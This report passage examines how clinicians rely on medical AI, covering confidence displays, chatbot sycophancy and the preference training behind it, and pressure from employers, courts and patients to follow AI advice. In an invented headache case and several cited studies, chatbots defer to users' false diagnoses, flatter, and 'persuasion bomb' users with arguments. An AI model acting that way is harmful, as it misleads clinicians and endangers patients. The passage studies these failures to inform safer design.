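Li and Steyvers tested the idea with 110 members of the public recruited online, not specifically clinicians. Participants watched three-second animations of moving dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, could revise their own answer, and learned the correct one. Each participant did this 100 times with one of five AIs.

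| AI accuracy | AI sensitivity | Participants alone | Participants with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Among the four equally accurate AIs, participants did better the more sensitive their AI's confidence was. They reached 78 per cent with the least accurate AI, more than with the 66 per cent accurate AI whose sensitivity was 0.89. A hospital that compares two products on accuracy alone could therefore buy the one that helps its physicians less.

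Gains in a clinic may not be this large. With a sensitivity of 0.99, confidence identifies the wrong answers almost perfectly, which makes them much easier to spot than a real product's mistakes. Participants also saw the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn what the scores meant. Physicians who rarely find out whether a diagnosis was correct may never learn that 80 per cent confidence is a warning sign in one program but not in another.

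Li and Steyvers point out that getting reliable confidence estimates from language models is still a research problem. A phrase such as "almost certainly endocarditis" may be a poor guide to the chance that the diagnosis is right. Displaying confidence as a percentage or a colour won't help physicians catch errors if the model's score is just as high when it is wrong as when it is right.

### Performance on similar past cases

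A hospital can tell clinicians how often a program has been right before, instead of relying on the program's own confidence. The simplest figure to give is its overall accuracy. Küper and colleagues truthfully told dermatologists that their AI was about 80 per cent accurate, but the dermatologists still rejected most of its useful corrections. Overall accuracy is a reason to follow a program in general, but like program A's score, it is the same for every patient.

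In a controlled study of 272 participants, showing how an AI had performed on earlier cases like the current one improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not. The study, discussed in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. The article is about physicians, but its abstract doesn't identify the participants as clinicians, so the result is a reason to test such displays on clinicians rather than evidence that they would benefit.

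Information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Suppose a program correctly classifies 90 per cent of all skin lesions but only 60 per cent of those on the soles of the feet, and reports 95 per cent confidence for both. A clinician could see from its record on sole lesions, but not from its stated confidence, that it is less reliable there. Participants with this information made better decisions but did not report understanding the AI any better, so people may be able to learn when to doubt a program without knowing why it fails.

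The approach depends on having enough similar patients whose true diagnoses are known. If there are only 20 such patients and the program was right about 12 of them, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. Including less similar patients would narrow that range but make the figure less relevant to the patient the physician is treating.

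## How chatbots give way to clinicians or argue them out of a correct view

A chatbot can change its answer when the clinician replies, unlike a heatmap or a confidence score, which stays the same. This should let each correct the other's mistakes, but it also means each can mislead the other. If a clinician mentions a wrong diagnosis, the chatbot may adopt it, and the clinician may then mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion. If the clinician instead questions a wrong answer, the chatbot may give so many arguments for it that the clinician abandons a correct view.

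### One patient, two conversations

An invented patient, a 71-year-old diabetic woman, has a new headache and a tender scalp. Her jaw starts to ache after a minute or two of chewing, and the ache stops when she rests it. These are typical signs of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause sudden blindness. Doctors who strongly suspect it start steroids at once, before tests confirm it.

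In the first conversation, her physician types in the findings and adds that this looks like a tension headache in someone who clenches her teeth. The chatbot replies that this is a very reasonable assessment and that clenching can make the jaw and scalp sore. It puts tension headache first and arteritis fourth. The physician sends the woman home with painkillers, more confident than before. If the physician had left out the tension headache diagnosis, the same chatbot would have put arteritis first.

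In the second conversation, the physician suspects arteritis, but the chatbot favours a tension headache. She asks whether the pain on chewing points to arteritis. The chatbot calls this an excellent question, then replies that jaw-joint disorders are far more common, that the patient's vision is normal and that steroids would raise her blood sugar. When the physician objects again, it gives a longer answer with a table comparing the two diagnoses. Everything in that answer is true, but none of it rules out arteritis, because vision is often normal until the damage is done. The physician has other patients waiting and gives way.

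The woman goes home untreated in both cases. A chatbot that simply agreed with physicians less often would be less likely to give way to a physician who is wrong, but more likely to argue one out of a correct view.

### Why training on human approval can produce agreement

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. One likely cause is the way developers adjust a model after its initial training on text. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second program learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like, and the developers adjust the model to produce answers that get high scores from this program.

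Training can teach a chatbot to agree with users without anyone intending it. If raters pick the more agreeable answer in 55 comparisons out of 100, the program that learns from their choices how to score answers will score agreement slightly higher. Repeatedly adjusting the chatbot towards higher scores can then turn that slight preference into a habit. Raters who share the user's mistake will also prefer the answer that repeats it.

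Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, summarises research by Sharma and colleagues in which people tended to prefer answers that matched their expectations over more accurate ones. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of task, which suggests that the cause is the training method rather than one company's product. *Helpful, harmless, honest* gives an extreme example in which models became much worse at simple arithmetic after a user stated that 1 + 1 = 956446.

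### When a second opinion is an echo

A trial with 70 physicians provides direct evidence that chatbots give way to clinicians. For *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that analysed a case and then compared its analysis with the physician's. In one arm, 43 physicians wrote down their own answers first and were supposed to paste them into the chat along with the case. The researchers had told the model to finish its own analysis before considering what the physician had written.

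The instruction often failed. Each physician listed up to three diagnoses and the model listed five, so a model that repeated three of the physician's diagnoses could add only two new ones. In 48 per cent of 29 sampled cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all of the physician's diagnoses. When the model produced its list without seeing the physician's, this happened in only 3 per cent of 29 cases. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 per cent.

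The sample covered only two written cases, and some of the repeated diagnoses were presumably right. In this arm, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose 52 times after they saw the model's output and fell 12 times. But 97 per cent of the physicians said that seeing its recommendations had made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses, and the model's agreement justifies more confidence only if it could have disagreed.

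The earlier example of 100 patients with chest pain shows why agreement is worth less when the software echoes the physician. Working alone, the physicians were right 70 per cent of the time. They agreed with the software on 70 patients and were right in 60 of those cases, or 86 per cent. In the 30 cases where they disagreed, the software was right in 20.

Now suppose the software is a chatbot that gives way in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right. It agrees with the physicians about 85 patients, and they are right about 65 of these, or 76 per cent. It also withholds 10 of the 20 warnings that could have corrected an error. If it always gave way, the physicians would learn nothing from its agreement.

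### How often models give way in medical tests

A model sometimes accepts a false premise even when the user doesn't argue for it. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) tested five models on 50 drugs, each with one brand name and one generic name. The researchers asked the models to write a letter saying that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. The request is illogical because both names refer to the same drug, and the researchers had already found that these models could match the names almost perfectly.

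GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B with 47. Llama3-70B did best but refused only 21. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Writing a letter on request is also different from endorsing a diagnosis. Still, the experiment shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it when the user's request assumes the opposite.

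#### Challenges from supposed physicians

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models that a hospital could run on its own computers respond when the user makes a false claim. The 1.2 million trials used 500 medical questions. The false claim came either with the question or after the model had answered correctly. The supposed user was a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson, and offered no evidence, one fabricated source or several. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model gave way.

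| | No evidence | One fabricated source | Several fabricated sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim came with the question | 1.99 | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| False claim came after a correct answer | 8.69 | 6.63 | 5.67 |

Overall, the models gave up a correct answer in 6.99 per cent of the trials where the user challenged it, and accepted 2.53 per cent of the false claims that came with the question. An earlier test, SycEval, found the opposite pattern, so it isn't clear that late challenges are generally more dangerous. Fabricated sources made the models more likely to accept a false claim that came with the question, but less likely to accept one that came as a challenge. This may be because the models spent more of their written reasoning assessing the user's claim and evidence when these arrived after the answer.

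Models gave way more often when the challenger claimed to be a physician, in 9.01 per cent of these trials compared with 5.05 per cent for laypeople. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds that a model gave way were 2.62 times as high with a physician as with a layperson. One version of DeepSeek-R1 abandoned its correct answer in 20.81 per cent of trials with a supposed physician.

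Some extra deference to physicians would be sensible, because their statements about disease are more likely to be true than a layperson's. This experiment can't show how often that deference would improve an answer, because every claim in it was false. But physicians who consult a chatbot to check their judgement need it to disagree when they are wrong, and telling it their profession may make that less likely.

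These rates may not apply to difficult diagnoses, because the questions came from health information for the public and each had one verified answer, such as the symptoms of a named disease. The rates also varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B gave way in under 1 per cent of trials, although it also judged every answer, including its own.

#### Patients who insist on a diagnosis

The rates were higher in *The Patient Is Always Right* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which tested diagnosis. Nine models each read 1,391 cases and ranked five possible diagnoses. Another language model then played the patient and insisted on a particular belief for three turns, without adding any symptoms or test results. It might claim to have read about the disease online or heard the diagnosis from another AI.

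When the belief was wrong, the models made it their leading diagnosis in 23.2 per cent of conversations on average. The figure rose to 32.1 per cent when the wrong diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one, which is the kind of mistake a physician is most likely to make. Two current commercial models had lower rates on these close alternatives, Claude Sonnet 5 (10.7 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Luna (15.7 per cent). Some models adopted diagnoses of diseases that the researchers had invented. Gemma-3-27B did so in half of the conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

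When patients suggested a close alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 per cent of conversations, often to one that neither it nor the patient had favoured. Patients who voiced mild doubt without naming a diagnosis caused more changes than most patients who named one. A physician therefore shouldn't treat a chatbot's change of diagnosis as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

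Manoranjan and colleagues drew most of their cases from a difficult collection, in which o3, a strong model of 2025, diagnosed only 51.1 per cent of cases correctly. Many of the models' first diagnoses were probably wrong too, so some of the changes replaced one mistake with another. This matters less to someone seeking a second opinion, because a model that switches to their mistaken belief appears to confirm it, whether or not its first answer was right. The experiment didn't include physicians, who may phrase their disagreement differently from a worried patient.

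### When the chatbot argues back

Evidence that chatbots argue users out of a correct view comes from a business task. Randazzo and colleagues studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check the model's output. Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, which may include those who didn't try to check it.

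When a consultant first challenged its recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 responded with apologies, flattery and promises to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of arguments, including claims about its own credibility and attempts to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

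Downes, a commentator on learning and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may have had no correct answer. The second point matters because a user who asks a model to justify its answer should expect a defense, which is a failure only if the answer is wrong or the arguments hide its weaknesses. Walsh reports that GPT-4 did defend wrong suggestions, but classifying its arguments doesn't measure how many consultants changed a correct decision because of them.

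In a June 2026 preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured the effect of AI arguments on people more directly, though not in medicine. They ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first, members of the public rated their agreement with a UK policy, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for a charity.

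Neither Randazzo and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues tested clinicians deciding about patients. Opinions about policy depend partly on values, whereas a physician can check a clinical judgment by examining the patient again or ordering a test. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed the AI to persuade, which a sensible hospital would not do. Knowledge may protect clinicians a little, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

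Chats in the NOHARM trial were short, so many physicians may never reach a second or third round of argument with a chatbot. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 14 of the 43 physicians who gave their own answers first wrote nothing to the model beyond the required input, but all 14 changed something in their answers after reading its reply. A chatbot's first reply may therefore matter more to clinicians than its later arguments.

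GPT-4 defended its answers against the consultants, while newer models dropped theirs when a simulated patient expressed mild doubt. The form of the challenge could explain this difference, since many consultants asked for clarification or justification while the patients only disagreed, but the models and tasks also differed. Researchers could test the explanation by having physicians either ask for reasons, express doubt or name another diagnosis in response to the same wrong answer. For now, the medical evidence that chatbots give way too easily is much stronger than the evidence that they argue physicians out of correct views.

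### What a better system would do

A better system would form its answer before it received the clinician's. Everett and colleagues' trial suggests that developers shouldn't rely on telling the model to do this, because it can still use anything in the conversation. Instead, the software can send the model only the case, save its answer and then add the clinician's view. The clinician could still write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, because the software can withhold it from the model.

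Having a model answer independently first doesn't always stop it from giving way, though. Ping and colleagues' models gave way to a false claim in about 7 per cent of trials, even though they had already answered correctly without seeing it. The software should therefore keep the original answer on the screen so that a clinician can see when the model's answer has changed.

The system would also state what would change its answer. For the woman with the headache, it could reply that arteritis is the most likely diagnosis, but that normal blood tests for inflammation would make it much less likely. The physician would then know what to check and have a way to settle the disagreement without arguing. The proposal is sensible, but none of these experiments tested it.

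#### New evidence and mere insistence

If the physician replied that she had seen hundreds of tension headaches, the chatbot should keep its answer, because her reply adds nothing about this patient. If she reported that the blood tests were normal, it should change its answer. Everett and colleagues describe a real case in which a model was right to change its answer. The model had stated that a patient had a fever, but after a physician objected, it conceded that 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) is not technically a fever.

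A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on a test that counted only how often a model accepts false claims. Developers should therefore measure both how often the model corrects a wrong answer after a sound objection and how often it keeps a right answer after an unsound one, much as RAIR and RSR do for clinicians. The patients in Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment never offered new findings, so the experiment can't show whether the models that resisted insistence would also have responded to evidence.

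Researchers have tested several ways to make models resist false claims. In one test, Chen and colleagues told models that they could reject a request and reminded them to recall the facts about the drug before answering. With both instructions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94 per cent of the illogical requests and explained why. But a physician has to know which fact is relevant to write such a reminder, and one who knows that might not need the chatbot.

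Chen and colleagues also trained two smaller models on 300 examples of illogical requests with suitable refusals. On cancer drugs that were not in the training examples, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12 to 100 per cent and Llama3-8B's from 30 to 99 per cent. After training, GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests and Llama3-8B with only 12, which would be a poor result in a clinic, although the researchers conclude that the training didn't make the models too quick to refuse. Medical training helped in Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment, where MedGemma-27B changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3 per cent of conversations about close alternatives, compared with 79.2 per cent for the general model it is based on.

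Giving a model the right answer helps only a little. When Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the model's instructions, it gave way to 6.30 per cent of challenges, compared with 7.80 per cent without the answer. A hospital that connects its chatbot to reliable guidelines therefore can't assume that the chatbot will stick to them when challenged.

Asking a model to reconsider may help or hurt. Okumura gave four models released in 2026 business data that were too weak to show cause and effect. When asked for practical advice, the models properly acknowledged this in 6.7 to 18.3 per cent of answers. When asked to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", they did so in 71.4 to 100 per cent. But the data were too weak in every scenario, so the experiment can't show whether the same request would also make models doubt a sound conclusion. The two models whose reasoning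 Ping and colleagues analysed gave way far more often when much of that reasoning re-examined their own earlier answer. This doesn't prove that re-examination caused them to give way, but it is a reason to point the model back to the patient's findings rather than to its previous reply.

#### Reducing the pressure of argument

Walsh recommends countering persuasion by training staff to recognise rhetorical tactics, checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral answers and using a second model to criticise the first. The same arguments might influence a second model that reads the whole exchange, so giving it only the case and the proposed answer would be safer.

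Shorter replies might also help. In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching, but it still matched them. Brevity alone therefore wouldn't make a wrong answer harmless, but a busy physician is more likely to check two reasons than a page of them.

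## Pressure from employers, courts, patients and workload

A clinician who sees that an AI recommendation is wrong may follow it anyway, because refusing it would take more effort or carry more personal risk. The clinician has weighed the evidence and disagrees with the recommendation, so this is not automation bias. Better explanations and confidence scores won't help much, because the clinician already suspects that the advice is wrong.

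Advice can become hard to refuse without any change to the software. Suppose a hospital installs a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. At first, nurses decide how to respond to each warning, but the hospital then adopts a protocol under which they draw blood and start fluids every time. Next, it requires anyone who departs from the protocol to type a reason, and later to get a doctor's approval. Finally, managers start counting these departures in performance reviews. The program still only advises, but a nurse who disagrees must now write a note, interrupt a doctor and risk a bad review.

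Each of these rules is sensible, because sepsis can kill quickly and a patient may die if a nurse overrides a correct warning. But they make it just as hard to override a wrong warning.

### Nurses and sepsis alerts

Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises what Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 about an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because it didn't take the patient's leukaemia into account. But she said hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which put him at risk of infection, and the sepsis test was negative.

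UC Davis replied that it recommends such protocols but doesn't require them, and that it disciplines nurses for an override only if they do something "blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse who strongly disagrees with an alert should use her judgement and contact the physician. The two accounts conflict over whether Beebe had a choice. The negative result doesn't show that the test was unnecessary, since many worthwhile tests turn out negative. But even if UC Davis described its policy correctly, permission to override an alert does little to help a nurse who believes she could get into trouble for doing so.

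In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, describes a more dangerous case. An elderly woman arrived with very low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them instead ordered a drug to raise the woman's blood pressure.

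The hospital declined to comment on the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. According to Hart, the software only raised a flag, and the protocol and the charge nurse turned it into an order. The patient avoided the fluids because one nurse was willing to argue and a doctor happened to be nearby.

Nobody knows how typical these individual nurses' accounts are. The union National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24 per cent said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17 per cent could override the algorithm, 31 per cent could not, and 34 per cent needed permission from a physician or supervisor, according to Becker's Hospital Review. About 160 nurses, or 16 per cent of the whole sample, therefore reported disagreeing with the software but being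 unable to override it on their own authority. A union survey may attract nurses with complaints, so the share among all nurses could be lower.

### An insurer's target for length of stay

The best-documented example of an employer measuring how closely staff follow an algorithm comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It used a program called nH Predict to estimate how many days patients would need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. According to Ars Technica's account of internal documents obtained by the health news outlet STAT, naviHealth told its case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3 per cent of the predicted number of days, then narrowed the target to 1 per cent in 2023. One former case manager told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing the target and for falling behind with her paperwork.

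For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is about five hours. STAT's own summary, in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes the 1 per cent as an overall target, so case managers may have had more freedom with individual patients than this suggests. But a case manager who let one patient stay longer would have had to shorten another patient's stay.

UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it doesn't use nH Predict to decide coverage, and a naviHealth spokesperson said in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* that the predictions "are estimates only". Patients and their families dispute this in a Minnesota lawsuit, and their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate from the predictions. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery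 in AI coverage denial case*, the remaining claims concern whether the insurer kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

The documents are good evidence that the target existed. That the software replaced clinicians' judgement is still only an allegation. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce the performance evaluations and pay records of its care coordinators and medical directors. These records could show whether departing from the predictions hurt anyone's career. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, shows the two sides still arguing over which defences UnitedHealth may raise.

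### How mock jurors judge clinicians who overrule AI

Clinicians may also worry about how a disagreement with AI would look in court. Hardly any real cases exist, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors. Bernstein and colleagues published one of the largest in 2025. More than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against radiologists who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

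The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

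The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Bernstein calls the increase from 56 to nearly 75 per cent an "AI penalty". The evidence that agreeing with the AI protects radiologists more than not using it is weaker, because each version had at most about 260 readers and the difference between 56 and 50 per cent could easily be due to chance.

Jurors may be fair in blaming a radiologist more for dismissing a correct AI warning, because that radiologist ignored information that a radiologist without AI never had. But whether dismissing the warning was careless depends on how often the AI's warnings are false. If 19 out of 20 are false, a careful radiologist will dismiss most of them and occasionally dismiss a correct one. Jurors who know only that the AI was right this time are likely to overestimate how much attention its warning deserved.

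A follow-up experiment with 282 participants found that judgements of the radiologist also depend on when they read the scan. In both versions, the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), nearly 75 per cent of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when they read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Participants may have taken the first reading as proof of an independent opinion, but the researchers didn't test the reason for the difference.

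#### A chemotherapy dose

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied the liability of a physician who chose between two treatments. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks, and the results were similar with everyone included.

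Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician then either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating implied less liability.

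Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
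|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the physician who rejected the AI's recommendation of the standard dose. That physician had gone against both the AI and normal practice, so comparing physicians who gave the same dose shows the AI's effect more clearly. In 2020, US adults rated a physician who gave the standard dose at 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it hadn't. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.09 and 3.87. The AI's support therefore raised the rating by 1.22 points with either dose, while giving the standard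 dose rather than the nonstandard one raised it by only 0.68.

In the 2023 US sample, agreeing with the AI raised ratings by 0.42 points and choosing the standard dose raised them by 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the earlier result held up. The four ratings were in the same order as before, but the benefit of agreeing with the AI was only about a third as large as in the earlier experiment. People may have become less impressed by AI, although the second experiment also worded its question differently.

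Unlike real jurors, these participants didn't hear opposing expert witnesses, and they rated reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, although Tobia and colleagues point out that what a jury would probably decide influences the terms of a settlement.

### What a clinician who fears blame will do

Suppose a physician prefers one of two treatments and an AI recommends the other. One treatment will help the patient and the other will harm them. Assume that every harmed patient sues and that juries behave roughly as they did in the brain-bleed case. The physician then loses 75 per cent of the lawsuits brought after overruling an AI that was right, and 50 per cent of those brought after following one that was wrong. The table shows the results for 100 such patients.

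| Physician's chance of being right | Harmed if the physician overrules the AI | Lawsuits lost | Harmed if the physician follows the AI | Lawsuits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 22.5 | 70 | 35 |
| 55% | 45 | 33.8 | 55 | 27.5 |

A physician who is 70 per cent sure of their own judgement would lose more lawsuits by following the AI, because doing so would harm many more patients. At 55 per cent, the physician would lose fewer lawsuits by following the AI, even though this would harm 10 more patients. At 60 per cent, the physician would lose the same number either way. On these assumptions, fear of blame leads physicians to follow advice they think is wrong only when they are fairly unsure. Tobia and colleagues make the same general point, that a high enough risk of harm can outweigh the legal advantage of agreeing with the AI.

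Fear of blame has a much larger effect when one of the two possible mistakes rarely leads to a lawsuit. Suppose the AI flags a possible brain bleed and the radiologist is 98 per cent sure that the scan is normal. If the radiologist dismisses 100 such warnings, 2 patients have an untreated bleed, and both may sue. If the radiologist orders further tests for all 100, 98 patients have tests they didn't need, and hardly any of them will sue. A 2 per cent chance of a brain bleed may well justify another test, but the radiologist would have the same legal incentive to order one if the chance were one in a thousand. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, makes this argument in Penn State Health News, saying that radiologists avoid disagreeing with AI and that patients go through anxiety, discomfort and follow-up tests as a result.

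The same fear can make clinicians reject good advice. Malpractice law has traditionally compared physicians with their colleagues. If an AI recommends an unusual dose that would suit a patient better, a physician who gives the usual dose can point out that others would have done the same. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes legal scholars who therefore consider it legally safest for physicians to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, although an AI used this way could never correct a mistake.

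The chemotherapy experiments suggest that this fear is exaggerated. In both US samples, jurors rated physicians who accepted a nonstandard recommendation at least as highly as those who rejected it. But physicians act on what they believe about the law, which may not match what juries do.

Some clinicians may decide it is safest not to ask the AI at all. One respondent to *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of UK general practitioners, feared that "a patient will sue me for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". The brain-bleed results partly support this fear, since participants blamed a radiologist who had no AI less often than one who had dismissed a correct AI warning. But if the AI is usually right, clinicians who avoid it will miss more diagnoses and give more patients grounds to sue.

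According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sokol reported in September 2026 that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The review warns that a clinician may be liable for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting correct advice.

### Patients who see a disagreement

Patients may also make clinicians uncomfortable about overruling an AI. In a project funded by the MPS Foundation, a panel of patients discussed six scenarios in which clinicians used AI decision support, focusing on diabetes and obstetrics. The panel accepted that the clinician was responsible for the final decision, but members became anxious and unsure whom to believe when the clinician and the AI disagreed. One said, "I'm going to lose confidence all round." They also asked why a clinic would have an AI if its clinicians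 didn't follow it.

In one scenario, a patient came to harm after a decision for which there was no clear national guidance. The panel thought the clinician would be blamed whether they followed or rejected the AI's suggestion, but particularly if they rejected it. The mock jurors reacted similarly, but the panel's view comes from a discussion among a few patients rather than an experiment, so it can't show how common such reactions are or how strongly they influence clinicians.

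A clinician who expects this reaction may defer to the AI or not mention its recommendation. If the clinician says only "I disagree with the program," the patient has to choose between two authorities. The patient might react better to a specific reason, such as "The program didn't account for your failing kidneys," which explains why the clinician is more likely to be right. Researchers could easily test this by showing patients the same consultation with and without the reason.

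### Lack of time

Clinicians who are short of time have a reason to choose the quicker response. They may accept a recommendation because overriding it means typing a reason and phoning a doctor, but ignore a drug alert because dismissing it takes one click and acting on it means finding another drug. A heavy workload can therefore cause over-reliance on one system and under-reliance on another in the same ward.

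Checking advice also takes time from other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American he estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, who still make the decisions, and that it tests and monitors the tools rigorously.

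The diagnostic trials by Goh and colleagues and by Qazi and colleagues provide little evidence about time pressure. All physicians within each trial had the same time limit, so neither trial can show whether they would have caught more of the AI's mistakes with more time. To measure this, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to a short or long time limit, give both groups the same cases and AI advice, and compare their RAIR and RSR.

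Lack of time can also undermine the precaution that impressed the mock jurors. A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the AI's result has to look again whenever the two disagree. If they disagree on 10 scans in 100, that means 10 extra readings. The radiologist may have time for these, but the AI saves no time on the other 90, and the hospital may have bought it to save time.

### Protecting clinicians who override

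The most direct remedy is to forbid employers to punish overrides. The *Right to Override Act*, which Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate on 9 October 2025, would do this for clinicians who overrule AI because they judge that doing so is appropriate for the patient. It would forbid penalties such as dismissal, worse schedules and bad performance reviews. Clinicians could sue, and the Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation. The bill also covers people who make coverage decisions for insurers, so it would apply if an insurer penalised staff for missing a target like the one STAT reported.

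However, the bill explicitly would not shield clinicians from malpractice claims over an override. It would generally bar employers from sharing data on an individual's overrides, but makes an exception for malpractice cases. A clinician who overruled an AI could therefore keep their job, but a jury could still hold the override against them.

The restriction on data might also make it harder for a hospital to help a doctor who keeps rejecting good advice. The bill might not have helped Beebe. It protects professionals acting within their scope of practice, and a hospital could argue that only a doctor may decide to depart from a sepsis protocol.

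LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) showed no action on the bill by late August 2026 beyond its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. For now, US clinicians depend largely on their employers' policies and whatever protection state law or a union contract gives them. Laws that require a human to make the final decision are a weak substitute for such protection if that person could be punished for disagreeing with the AI.

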